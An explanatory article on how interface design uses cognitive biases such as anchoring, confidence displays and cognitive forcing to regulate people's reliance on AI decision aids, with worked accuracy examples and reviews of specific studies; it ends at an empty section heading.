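# Using cognitive biases in interface design to regulate people's trust in AI

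## Trust, reliance and anchoring in decisions made with AI advice

An AI decision aid recommends an answer, and a person makes the decision. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion, a model labels the lesion malignant, and the dermatologist decides whether to take a biopsy. Recruiters, loan officers and judges who set bail use similar aids. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, so institutions want a person to make the final decision even where the AI is more accurate. They also hope that this person will catch the AI's mistakes.

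To catch an AI's mistakes, people need to know when to follow its advice and when to overrule it, which they judge rather badly. Some designers have turned to psychology for help. Human judgement is biased in predictable ways, for instance towards the first answer a person sees. An interface can use this bias by showing the AI's answer immediately when the AI is more likely to be right, and delaying or hiding it when the person is. Whether this works and whether anyone should do it are open questions, and researchers add to the confusion by using a few terms loosely.

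The order of work also matters. Under *advice first*, the person sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. Under *answer first*, the person commits to an answer, then sees the recommendation and may revise. Experimenters like answer first because it records what the person thought unaided. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) observes that many real jobs don't include a step where people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

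### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system, the expectation that its advice will be good, while reliance is the behaviour of following that advice. Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely.

Trust and reliance are only loosely connected. A clerk in a hurry may follow a system he distrusts, and a confident surgeon may ignore one she trusts, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system (a program that advises by applying specialists' knowledge). The information helped people judge how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust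 in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). Many later studies measured reliance but reported it as trust.

Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Mehrotra and colleagues trace both concerns to before modern AI, citing the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s, whose users sometimes accepted plainly incorrect advice, and accidents that researchers blamed partly on operators' distrust of their control systems.

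Trust calibration is the process of matching a person's trust to the AI's performance, either overall or in the case at hand. The difference matters in practice, because someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust overall but still doesn't know which answers to reject. The literature has not settled on one meaning. Several definitions that Mehrotra and colleagues collected describe a match between what a person believes about a system and what the system can do. Another counts the tasks on which people used correct predictions and ignored wrong ones, which amounts to measuring the accuracy of their final decisions.

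Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI advice. Designers usually hope for complementary performance, which is joint accuracy higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that many human-AI teams don't achieve this. Any gain over the better partner has to come from complementary cases, which only the person or only the AI would get right alone, so no interface can produce such a gain if the two make all the same mistakes.

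### What agreement measures

Most experiments measure reliance by counting how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. This count is easy to collect and needs no questionnaire, and when people see the advice before answering, it is often the only evidence of reliance available. But agreement can reflect several different things, which the count does not separate.

The rate at which people agree with an AI does not measure whether its advice was good. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If the person accepts the seven correct recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, their decisions are 100% accurate. If the three they reject are all correct, their accuracy falls to 40%, although the agreement rate is still 70%.

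People may also agree with an AI by coincidence rather than because it influenced them. If a person would have given the same answer anyway, an observer cannot detect any reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also restricts reliance to these cases.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, so it was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. In roughly ten of those 23, the person had independently made the same mistake. In the other 13 or so, the person had started out right and stayed right 80% of the time, so the wrong advice changed a correct answer in fewer than three cases. Simply counting how often people agreed with wrong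 advice would therefore attribute 12 or 13 errors to over-reliance. Under-reliance was the bigger problem. When the AI was right and the person had started out wrong, people switched to its answer in only 34% of cases.

Those two percentages don't distinguish a person who takes too little advice overall from one who takes it on the wrong occasions. Berger and colleagues separate these problems with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell good advice from bad separately from a general readiness to accept advice of any quality. They found that people fell short on both. Guo and colleagues make a similar split by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and they use it to explain a puzzling result in earlier work. Teams that do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone appear to under-rely on the AI, since following it every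 time would have done better. Yet most of such a team's errors, when examined case by case, turn out to be acceptances of wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance. Both descriptions can be true of the same people, because under-reliance here refers to how often they follow the AI overall, while over-reliance refers to single cases judged in hindsight.

### Anchoring and related ideas

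Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first value or answer seen. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The wheel looked random, but the experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

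People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median guess was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by far too little.

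When the AI's advice comes first, its answer is the likely anchor. Asking people to answer first does not remove anchoring, because they may then anchor on their own initial guess. Unlike the number spun on the wheel, which carried no information about the United Nations, an AI recommendation usually carries some information about the case, and researchers dispute whether following it is anchoring at all.

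For numerical judgements there is a standard measure of the pull, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means that the advice changed nothing, and one means that the person adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the typical weight for advice in general was about 0.3. In the paper's own experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence was greater when time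 was short.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking and checking for oneself, and some researchers count anchoring on AI advice as one facet of it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they adopt a wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues measured errors of commission by counting how often experts abandoned an initially correct judgement after faulty AI advice, and put the rate at about 7%. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

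Psychologists often explain such effects by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. Accepting an answer that is already on the screen asks little of anyone; checking it takes System 2. (The names are shorthand for types of processing, and do not refer to two separate parts of the brain.)

A nudge is a feature of presentation that predictably changes behaviour without removing any option, such as displaying the AI's answer prominently while keeping every other answer one click away. Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by imposing a delay or requiring them to answer first. Many nudges work through System 1, while cognitive forcing is meant to engage System 2. The two categories overlap, because a delay removes no options and so also fits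 the definition of a nudge.

### How reliance turns into accuracy

For decisions with two options, such as biopsy or no biopsy, a short identity ties reliance to joint accuracy. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the rate at which the person's final answer agrees with the AI when the AI is right, and *w* the rate of agreement when it is wrong. The person can end up right by going along with right advice, which happens in a share *a·r* of all cases. The other route is to reject wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*), and with only two options whoever rejects the wrong one lands on the right one. So:

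joint accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding. This formula fails when there are three or more options, because a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

Take an AI that is right 70% of the time, and a person who agrees with it in 85% of the cases where it is right and in 50% of those where it is wrong. Joint accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.745. Spread over a hundred cases, the outcomes look like this:

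| | AI right (70 cases) | AI wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 59.5 correct | 15 wrong (over-reliance) |
| Final answer differs from the AI | 10.5 wrong (under-reliance) | 15 correct |

The pair outscores the AI, 74.5 to 70, because the 15 good rejections outnumber the 10.5 bad ones. If the person alone would score below 74.5, the result is complementary performance.

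Suppose a designer adds a warning to reduce over-reliance, and it lowers both rates of agreement by ten percentage points, to *r* = 0.75 and *w* = 0.40. Joint accuracy falls to 0.705. Over-reliance drops from 15 cases to 12, but people also reject correct advice in seven more cases. If the warning lowered only *w*, joint accuracy would rise to 0.775.

The more accurate the AI, the more a design that makes people warier must lower *w* for each point it lowers *r* to avoid doing harm. The reduction in *w* must be more than 2⅓ points when the AI is 70% accurate, and more than nine when it is 90% accurate.

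Getting people to follow the AI more often is easier, but the resulting gain in accuracy can mislead. If the rates of following right and wrong advice both rise by ten points, joint accuracy goes up to 0.785, although the person has become no better at spotting errors and over-reliance has grown from 15 cases to 18. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that reporting only accuracy can make greater reliance look like better judgement. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong agrees with both at the same rate. By the identity, their expected accuracy is then no higher than the AI's own, and they can match it only by agreeing every time and so contributing nothing.

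The aim is therefore selective reliance, which means raising *r* and lowering *w* together. Changing each by ten points from the same starting point gives 0.845, better than any of the other changes. This requires estimating, before anyone knows the right answer, whether the person should rely on the AI or on their own judgement in each case. Researchers call the estimated probability that the person or the AI is right on a given case that party's *correctness likelihood*. An *adaptive scheme* is an interface that changes how it presents advice from case to case, according to an estimate of which of the two the person should rely on.

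People who want to calibrate trust in AI disagree about what to do with the cognitive biases that interfere with it. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, regard biases as features of human thinking that designers may either mitigate or harness. They caution that both approaches may reduce users' agency, since biases mostly operate without our awareness. Some people want the interface to use anchoring and similar effects to steer users towards their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right. Others want it to counter biases by making users reason about the case themselves before they can accept the AI's answer. A third group wants to tell users openly how likely the AI is to be right and let them decide how much weight to give its advice.

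## The case for using biases to steer reliance

The main argument for steering reliance is that the timing of an AI's recommendation can bias people either way. People who see it before answering tend to rely on it, while those who have already answered tend to stick with their answer. If no timing is neutral, a designer may as well choose the one that favours whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the AI.

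*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used anchoring to increase people's reliance on the AI when it was more likely to be correct than they were, and cognitive forcing to make them think for themselves when they were more likely to be correct. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader scheme called FASCAI (Fast and Slow Collaborative AI), which chooses among five ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine.

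The general idea is slightly older. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) noted that casinos, addictive apps and advertisers already exploit biases to manipulate people, and proposed using the same knowledge constructively. It identified 20 biases relevant to AI design, four for each of five stages, from how information reaches a person to how the person decides. Some of its suggestions would counteract a bias, while others would exploit one. For example, the "IKEA effect", our tendency to overvalue things we made ourselves, might make users more willing to accept an AI's explanations. Several of these ideas would increase trust in an AI whether or not it deserves it. Ma and colleagues' scheme instead makes the steering depend on an estimate of who is likely to be right.

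In 2026, Pareek and colleagues organised a workshop on biases and trust in AI at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They note that some researchers now argue for harnessing biases to encourage appropriate reliance, and cite Ma and colleagues as an example. They also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which an AI that framed its explanations as questions helped people spot flawed logic. Their caveat about users' agency applies to these designs too, and they left the question of whether designers should harness biases at all for the workshop to discuss.

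### Why training and information may not be enough

Gulati and colleagues say that teaching people about their biases, the obvious alternative to using them in design, is a useful first step but generally not enough. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the poor monitoring that occurs when people juggle several tasks.

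Expertise doesn't seem to protect people either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used signal detection theory to compare interfaces with and without a recommendation. Experts told cases apart better than novices did, but a visible recommendation shifted both groups' decision thresholds, meaning how much evidence they wanted before deciding one way. Overall performance stayed the same, so checking only accuracy would have missed the change.

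One result suggests that this pessimism goes too far. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices made their own probability judgements and then looked at a model's. Their judgements became better calibrated without any instruction, although much more elaborate training had done little to improve this skill. People can evidently learn something about probability from an AI, but it is unclear whether that would help them resist an anchor.

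A designer could also display the AI's confidence and let people decide how to use it, but they would need to know their own chance of being right too. If the AI has a 65% chance of being right, a person should follow it when their own chance is 55% and overrule it when their own chance is 75%. In a small study by Ma and colleagues, people's stated confidence had no statistical relation to their accuracy, so most of them could not have made this comparison reliably. Many people also find probabilities hard to interpret, particularly under time pressure. Ma and colleagues therefore had the system compare the two likelihoods and adjust the interface accordingly.

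They make a similar objection to earlier adaptive schemes that were based only on the AI. Some of these gave people extra time to think whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. But an unsure AI may still be more likely to be right than the person using it, and in that case encouraging doubt would do harm.

Other researchers propose adjusting people's self-confidence directly. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from behavioural experiments with 121 participants, that bringing self-confidence to a suitable level could improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is an upper bound. A real system would need to predict people's self-confidence to know when to intervene, and the study's simple machine-learning models did so with only 67% accuracy.

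### How steering could raise accuracy

Steering could work even if people never get any better at judging advice. Imagine 100 two-option cases in two groups of 50. The AI is right 90% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second, where the person is the better judge. Suppose that under advice first, people agree with 90% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and that under answer first they agree with 75% and 40%. These numbers are invented, but the identity from the previous section then gives the joint accuracy of each design:

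| Order of work | AI is the better judge | Person is the better judge | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first throughout | 84% | 60% | 72% |
| Answer first throughout | 73.5% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Advice first only where the AI is better | 84% | 67.5% | 75.75% |
| Advice first only where the person is better | 73.5% | 60% | 66.75% |

The third design works best because 25 of the AI's 30 wrong answers are in the second group, where answering first makes people warier. Compared with showing advice first throughout, it reduces agreement with wrong advice from 70% to 45%, but agreement with right advice only from 90% to about 85%. People rely on the AI more selectively, although they have learned nothing.

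The last row shows the risk. A system that misjudges who is better does more damage than one that never adapts.

The argument also depends on the order of work making a real difference. The AI's estimates influenced the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study, which suggests that it can. But Ganapini and colleagues still consider it an open question whether AI recommendations produce a significant anchoring effect, and whether that effect is as strong as the effect of nudges from people. If the anchoring effect were weak, most of the gain in the table would disappear.

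### Changing the order of work or hiding the answer

Ma and colleagues tested their designs on a simple task in which participants saw five facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each case, the system used the AI's calibrated confidence as the likelihood that the AI was correct. It estimated the participant's likelihood of being correct from how they would probably do on similar cases.

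The first design, *Adaptive Workflow*, changes when participants see the AI's recommendation, depending on whether they or the AI are more likely to be correct. If the system estimates that the AI is 80% likely to be correct and the participant 65%, it shows the recommendation immediately. If the estimates are 60% for the AI and 75% for the participant, it asks for an initial answer before showing the recommendation, then asks for a final decision. One participant reported paying closer attention when asked to answer first, and said of the other cases that "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment", as the design intends.

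Adaptive Workflow always shows the recommendation eventually, so it never deprives anyone of good advice. But a person who answers first and then finds that the AI agrees may become very sure of a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues describe this as a possible case of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

The second design, *Adaptive Recommendation*, always explains the AI's prediction using LIME, a widely used method for showing which features of a case influenced a model. When the AI's estimated likelihood of being correct is higher than the participant's, the design also shows the AI's recommendation. When the participant's is higher, it hides the recommendation, and the participant has to decide from the facts and the explanation. Ma and colleagues considered removing the AI's help completely in these cases, but that would have wasted any useful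 information it could provide. They kept the explanation because earlier research had found that people think more analytically when they get an explanation without a recommendation.

Hiding recommendations withholds some correct advice. Participants also saw no recommendation so often that they seemed to grow sceptical of the AI in general, which could make them ignore good advice when it did appear. This would weaken the anchoring effect in the cases where the designers wanted it. Ma and colleagues' own trial nevertheless found that both designs modestly improved joint accuracy.

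Both designs steer people without telling them the estimates. Ma and colleagues also tested an open version that showed the two likelihoods side by side, but about a quarter of its users said they ignored them. They also argued that the implicit designs are safer because a doctor who sees an inflated estimate of her own ability might become overconfident in her diagnosis. This argument seems weaker to the extent that an implicit design relies on the same estimate. If the system underrates the doctor, it will show her a wrong recommendation first when she could have done better alone, and she will have no number on the screen to question. Ma and colleagues accept that this could be dangerous in high-risk settings, and advise designers to confirm that the estimates are reliable before deploying the system.

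They also suggest several designs that they did not test:

- **Wording.** An interface could say that the AI "has a 75% chance to make a correct prediction" when it wants to encourage reliance, and that it has a 25% chance of being wrong when it wants to encourage doubt. The two statements are equivalent, but people may react to them differently.
- **Selective explanations.** Explanations tend to increase trust in an AI even when its answer is wrong. The interface could therefore show them only when the AI has the higher correctness likelihood.
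- **Playing devil's advocate.** The model of the person can also predict which answer they will give. If the person and the AI are likely to agree and neither is likely to be right, the system could argue against their shared answer.

The devil's advocate would help when the person and the AI are about to make the same mistake. In that case, it makes little difference who answers first.

### FASCAI's five modes

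Ma and colleagues designed their interfaces to improve decisions. Ganapini and colleagues point out that an organisation may want other things too, such as speed, privacy or staff who learn on the job, and that these should affect how the system steers people. They distinguish five modes of interaction, which demand progressively more effort from the person and leave them more autonomy. Their example is online shopping:

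1. **The AI decides alone.** It buys a product for the customer.
2. **A System 1 nudge.** It puts a product in the customer's cart, and the customer decides whether to keep it. This is advice first, and it relies on anchoring.
3. **A System 2 nudge.** The customer picks a product, and the AI then proposes an alternative. This is answer first, and comparing the two options is meant to prompt slow thinking.
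4. **A metacognitive nudge.** The customer picks a product, and the AI asks whether they would like to see alternatives. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, and the question prompts customers to consider how sure they are.
5. **The person decides alone.** The customer shops without any help.

A decision aid would choose a mode based on the AI's confidence in the current case and whether the AI or the person has done better on similar problems. Both inputs serve decision quality, which Ganapini and colleagues treat as fundamental. Their worked example also includes human agency and "upskilling", meaning that people improve with practice. The table below shows every mode they assign and the value that their reasoning for each assignment mainly supports.

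| AI's confidence | AI has the better record | Person has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | **System 2 nudge.** Upskilling: the person can improve on past results by comparing their answer with the AI's. | **Person decides alone.** Agency: the person is the better judge and the AI is unsure, so there is no reason to interfere. |
| Medium | **System 1 nudge.** Decision quality: the person would probably do badly without help. | **Metacognitive nudge.** Agency: a capable person decides whether help is worth having. |
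| High | **AI decides alone.** Decision quality: the AI is probably right, and the person can still learn by watching. | **System 2 nudge.** Decision quality: the person thinks first, and a confident second opinion makes them more attentive. |

Ganapini and colleagues attach conditions to some cells. For the low-confidence case on the left, they suggest telling the person that the AI is unsure, so that automation bias doesn't sway the final decision. The metacognitive nudge also discloses the AI's confidence and track record. It takes time and effort, and they recommend it only for experts who can assess their own abilities reliably. Ma and colleagues' finding about self-confidence suggests that people who can do this may be hard to find, at least among non-experts.

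The paper is inconsistent about when to use anchoring, the System 1 nudge. Its table puts the nudge at medium AI confidence, but its text recommends it when the AI is highly confident and has the better record. The text later assigns that same situation to the AI alone. So when the AI has the better record, the text gives two modes for high confidence and none for medium confidence.

This affects both who decides and how often the anchor is wrong. If the table is right, the scheme uses anchoring when the AI's confidence is only moderate, and removes the person from the decision when it is highest. If the first passage in the text is right, the person keeps the final say in the highest-confidence cases, and the anchor is more often correct. Ganapini and colleagues, citing the proposal for the European AI Act, expect organisations to rule out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk settings.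 A System 1 nudge at high confidence would be the natural replacement for those decisions.

FASCAI and Adaptive Workflow can also recommend opposite things. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right, which counts as low confidence, and the person has a 50% chance and a worse record. Adaptive Workflow shows the AI's advice first because the AI is more likely to be right. FASCAI has the person answer first to support learning and agency, which may reduce accuracy. An emergency room that cared mostly about speed could fill in the table differently, and the system could revise it over time if decisions got worse. Ganapini and colleagues presented FASCAI as a proposal for other researchers to test and reported no experiments of their own.

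### Distorting the displayed confidence

A designer can also change the confidence level that the interface displays, without changing the order of work. If people give too little weight to an AI's answer when its confidence is shown as 70%, the interface could display 85% instead.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks with two options each: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, and a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the AI's advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their own. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people, which made it reasonably well calibrated.

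They first collected several thousand responses and trained a model of how people use advice. In this model a person decides whether to react to the advice at all, and then how far to move. People changed their response about half the time. The researchers next searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. They used the following formula, in which *A* is the size of the AI's original log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong):

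displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's confidence unchanged. Raising α makes the displayed confidence climb faster as the AI becomes surer, and raising β increases the minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, the display shows 60% confidence as 80% and never falls below 73%. Neither parameter changes the recommended answer. The search produced a large β, which suggests that people ignore advice unless the AI appears fairly confident.

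Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated confidence. Inflating the confidence improved participants' final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They repeated two of the tasks with 50 people each in the United Kingdom, where inflated confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 points overall. The gain was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries.

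These results don't show that people became more selective. For paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time, while people working alone were right only 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In the American experiment, too, the gains were larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. An inflated display also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and with a weaker AI or more capable users it could easily lower accuracy. The study did not include expert tasks or examine what happens once users notice that an AI showing 90% confidence is wrong more than 10% of the time.

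In principle, the same method could be selective. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe a simplified person who follows advice only if its displayed confidence is more than ten points above their own. Suppose this person feels 75% sure but is right only 56% of the time, and the AI is 80% sure. If the display shows 80%, the person ignores the AI, because the gap is only five points. If it shows 86%, they follow the AI, and their chance of being right rises from 56% to 80%. For other combinations, the best display would understate the AI's confidence. In practice, this would require an accurate model of each user, which the researchers didn't have. They describe the altered display as a possible nudge for people who have little feel for probabilities, but acknowledge that it can mislead users and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

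Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based their distortion on an existing theory of how people perceive probabilities. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula describes the perceived probability *w* of a stated probability *p*:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

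A lower γ means greater distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, which earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. They correct for this by inverting the formula. If people hear 90% as 80%, the interface should display a true 80% as 90% so that they get roughly the right impression.

They tested the correction in two experiments, each with five versions of the display. In the first, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers. For each of 20 loans, they rated how likely they were to approve it, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. They received small bonuses for good decisions and penalties for bad ones. After each case, participants in both experiments learned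 the outcome and rated their trust in the system.

Calibrating the model barely changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Adding the prospect-theory correction to the calibrated model made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than under any other version, except in the loan experiment, where the difference from a corrected but uncalibrated model was not significant. People reported about the same trust in every version except a control with random outcomes, which they trusted less. The display had changed people's reliance on the model but not their reported trust in it.

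Nizri and colleagues measured how closely decisions tracked the predictions, not whether the decisions were good. Following a probability more closely should help when the model is accurate and calibrated, but they did not report joint accuracy. The cancelled picnics were also hypothetical. A value of γ estimated for a whole country will be wrong for many individuals.

A display that improves people's immediate decisions may do little to help them learn. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the novices learned from a model that appeared less certain than they were, which made their overly extreme judgements more realistic, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues improved decisions by making the AI appear more certain. An organisation that wants both good decisions and upskilling, as in FASCAI's example, may therefore have to choose which goal to prioritise when setting the displayed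 number.

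## The case for making people think for themselves

Designers who steer how much people rely on an AI accept that people often agree with it without checking its answer, and try to get them to do so mostly when the AI is right. The opposing view is that the interface should get people to check the AI's answers, because someone who has learned to accept whatever appears first will catch few of its mistakes.

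People who hold this view also worry that steering will weaken people's skills. Under a steering scheme, a dermatologist sees the AI's label first in cases where she is the weaker judge, so she gets the least practice on the cases she most needs to practice. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, asks whether clinicians who routinely review AI diagnoses still develop the reasoning they would have learned by working unaided. De Jong also cites research in which chatbots improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their own accuracy.

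Some evidence suggests that the form of AI help affects how much people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations, which give only the AI's reasons, with explanations that contrast those reasons with the answer a person would probably have given. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more, without reducing accuracy. This suggests that people learn less from ordinary AI help than they could, but not that it erodes skills they already have.

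The psychological argument comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. People avoid checking every explanation an AI gives because it is hard work, so explanations don't expose the AI's mistakes as reliably as designers had hoped. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rely on that. An explanation can improve this impression regardless of its content. If this is right, better explanations won't help much until something makes people read them.

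All this assumes that people could spot the AI's errors if they tried. If they couldn't, making them think wastes their time and may lead them to overrule good advice. The main objection to cognitive forcing is that it slows down every case, including the many in which the AI is right, and may make people rely less on correct advice as well as wrong advice.

### How the designs work

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause for "diagnostic time-outs" or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Diagnostic errors stem more often from bias and poor use of information than from ignorance. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies have found that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases does.

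The simplest design requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. They then have something to compare the advice with, and if the AI disagrees, they may be curious about why. Delaying the advice works similarly but doesn't require an answer. People form a guess while they wait, then check whether the AI's explanation supports it.

Another option is to show advice only on request. People who ask for advice may read it more carefully, and this design also avoids *reactance*, the resistance people can feel towards unsolicited advice that contradicts them. It is a light form of forcing, since people can request the advice immediately.

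Two other designs change the content of the advice. One explains only part of the AI's reasoning, so that people have to work out the rest. The other replaces a statement with a question and leaves people to draw their own conclusion.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a different account of why such designs might work. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they expect to gain from it, and forcing them to think means that accepting the answer is no longer the easy option. If so, designers could also reduce over-reliance without forcing, by making answers easier to check.

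*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that existing forcing designs still explain only the machine's choice. Withholding the recommendation pushes people to consider other options, but a doctor who suspects a different disease gets no help testing that idea.

### The first experiment on AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it suggested replacing a different one.

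Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one required people to answer before seeing the advice, one made them click a button to see it, and one made them wait 30 seconds, presented as the time the AI took to process the image. Some people worked without any AI. Each participant tried two of the designs.

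When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. That is a large drop, but people working alone still did far better on the same questions. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient. The last column is an estimate from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

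| | All questions | AI wrong | AI right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Ordinary designs | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Overall accuracy was about the same with or without forcing, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. The estimates suggest this is because forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five when the AI was right, which was three times as often. Forcing would have looked better with a less accurate AI. The objection about correct advice therefore seems to hold here, although the researchers did not directly test the loss of about five points.

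The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether asking people to answer first works better than making them press a button or wait.

When the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions that they trusted and liked least and found most difficult. This is a correlation across conditions, and the direct comparison between forcing and ordinary designs is weaker. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often could be due to chance. Slightly lower trust also seems reasonable for an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time.

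Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The difference in benefit was clearest on the full task, which required getting both the ingredient and its replacement right. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half, but only from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half. For the ingredient alone, the two halves improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points.

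Forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who already do well and those who don't. Oddly, people who enjoy thinking liked forcing less, while the others didn't seem to mind it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a lower need for cognition might benefit from stricter designs. They also suggest saving forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Ma and colleagues later did something similar, asking for a first answer only when the person was the better judge.

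### Partial explanations

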